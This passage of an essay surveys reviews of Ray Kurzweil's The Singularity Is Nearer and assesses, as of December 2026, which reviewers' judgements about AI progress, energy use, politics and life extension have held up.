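Only the Cato reviewer explains how misalignment works, and he worries more about government surveillance and censorship. Nautilus accuses Kurzweil of dismissing the perils as unlikely incidents on the way to utopia. That is somewhat unfair, since Kurzweil writes, in a line Kean quotes, that failure would put human survival in question. John Hawkins, in *The many and the singularity*, a review for the Morning Star, quotes a similar warning about "an existential catastrophe", but he is more interested in who the Singularity is for. He suspects that the elite will merge with machines while everyone else puts up with it.

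This is partly because literary reviewers thought Kurzweil was worrying about the wrong things. Rothfeld calls his scenarios dramatic and fanciful and wishes he had written about misinformation, online radicalisation and the effect of social media on teenage girls. Those harms were already happening in 2024, so her complaint made sense. But because of this focus, readers of the Post, the Times and The American Scholar could finish a review without learning that Kurzweil considers misaligned AI a threat, or being able to judge whether his answer to it is any good.

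### The reviews in December 2026

The judgements that took the AI forecast seriously have held up best. Kirkus's "plausible, if not inevitable" looks right, and so do the remarks by Rich and Honigmann that Kurzweil now seems conservative. Robbins's "right on track" was premature when he wrote it in 2023, but three years later it fairly describes AI's progress.

Reviewers' confident claims about what AI can't do have held up poorly. In 2025, Sarosiek cited a 2023 paper on GPT-4 to argue that models such as GPT and Gemini lack commonsense reasoning. Horgan called the technology behind ChatGPT "automated-plagiarism algorithms", which is hard to apply to a system that proves theorems nobody had proved before. Morgan cited CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, as proof that computers can't extract meaning from images. But Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich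 had already reported in September 2024 that their system could solve all the image puzzles in a widely used version. Sarosiek and Morgan also hold that a machine can't truly understand anything. No test score could refute that view, but it doesn't count against the 2029 forecast, which is about what machines can do.

The New Republic's review reported that computing was expected to use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2026. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent in 2024 and would use about 3 percent in 2030. The review's figure was several times too high, although powering AI is a serious local problem in some places.

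Rothfeld's word "fanciful" looks weaker now that AI companies restrict their models for fear of helping people make biological weapons. The political objections have held up better. Governments have postponed some AI rules and are still arguing over whether limits on autonomous weapons should be binding, which fits Honigmann's remark that politics isn't improving exponentially.

The reviewers' doubts about Kurzweil's predictions for the body also still stand. Becker notes that Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, which evidently didn't happen. Kean concedes that his review might look silly in the late 2030s, when he will be ten years younger if Kurzweil is right. Only a few dozen people have a brain–computer interface from Neuralink or Synchron, and none uses it to think with a computer in the cloud.
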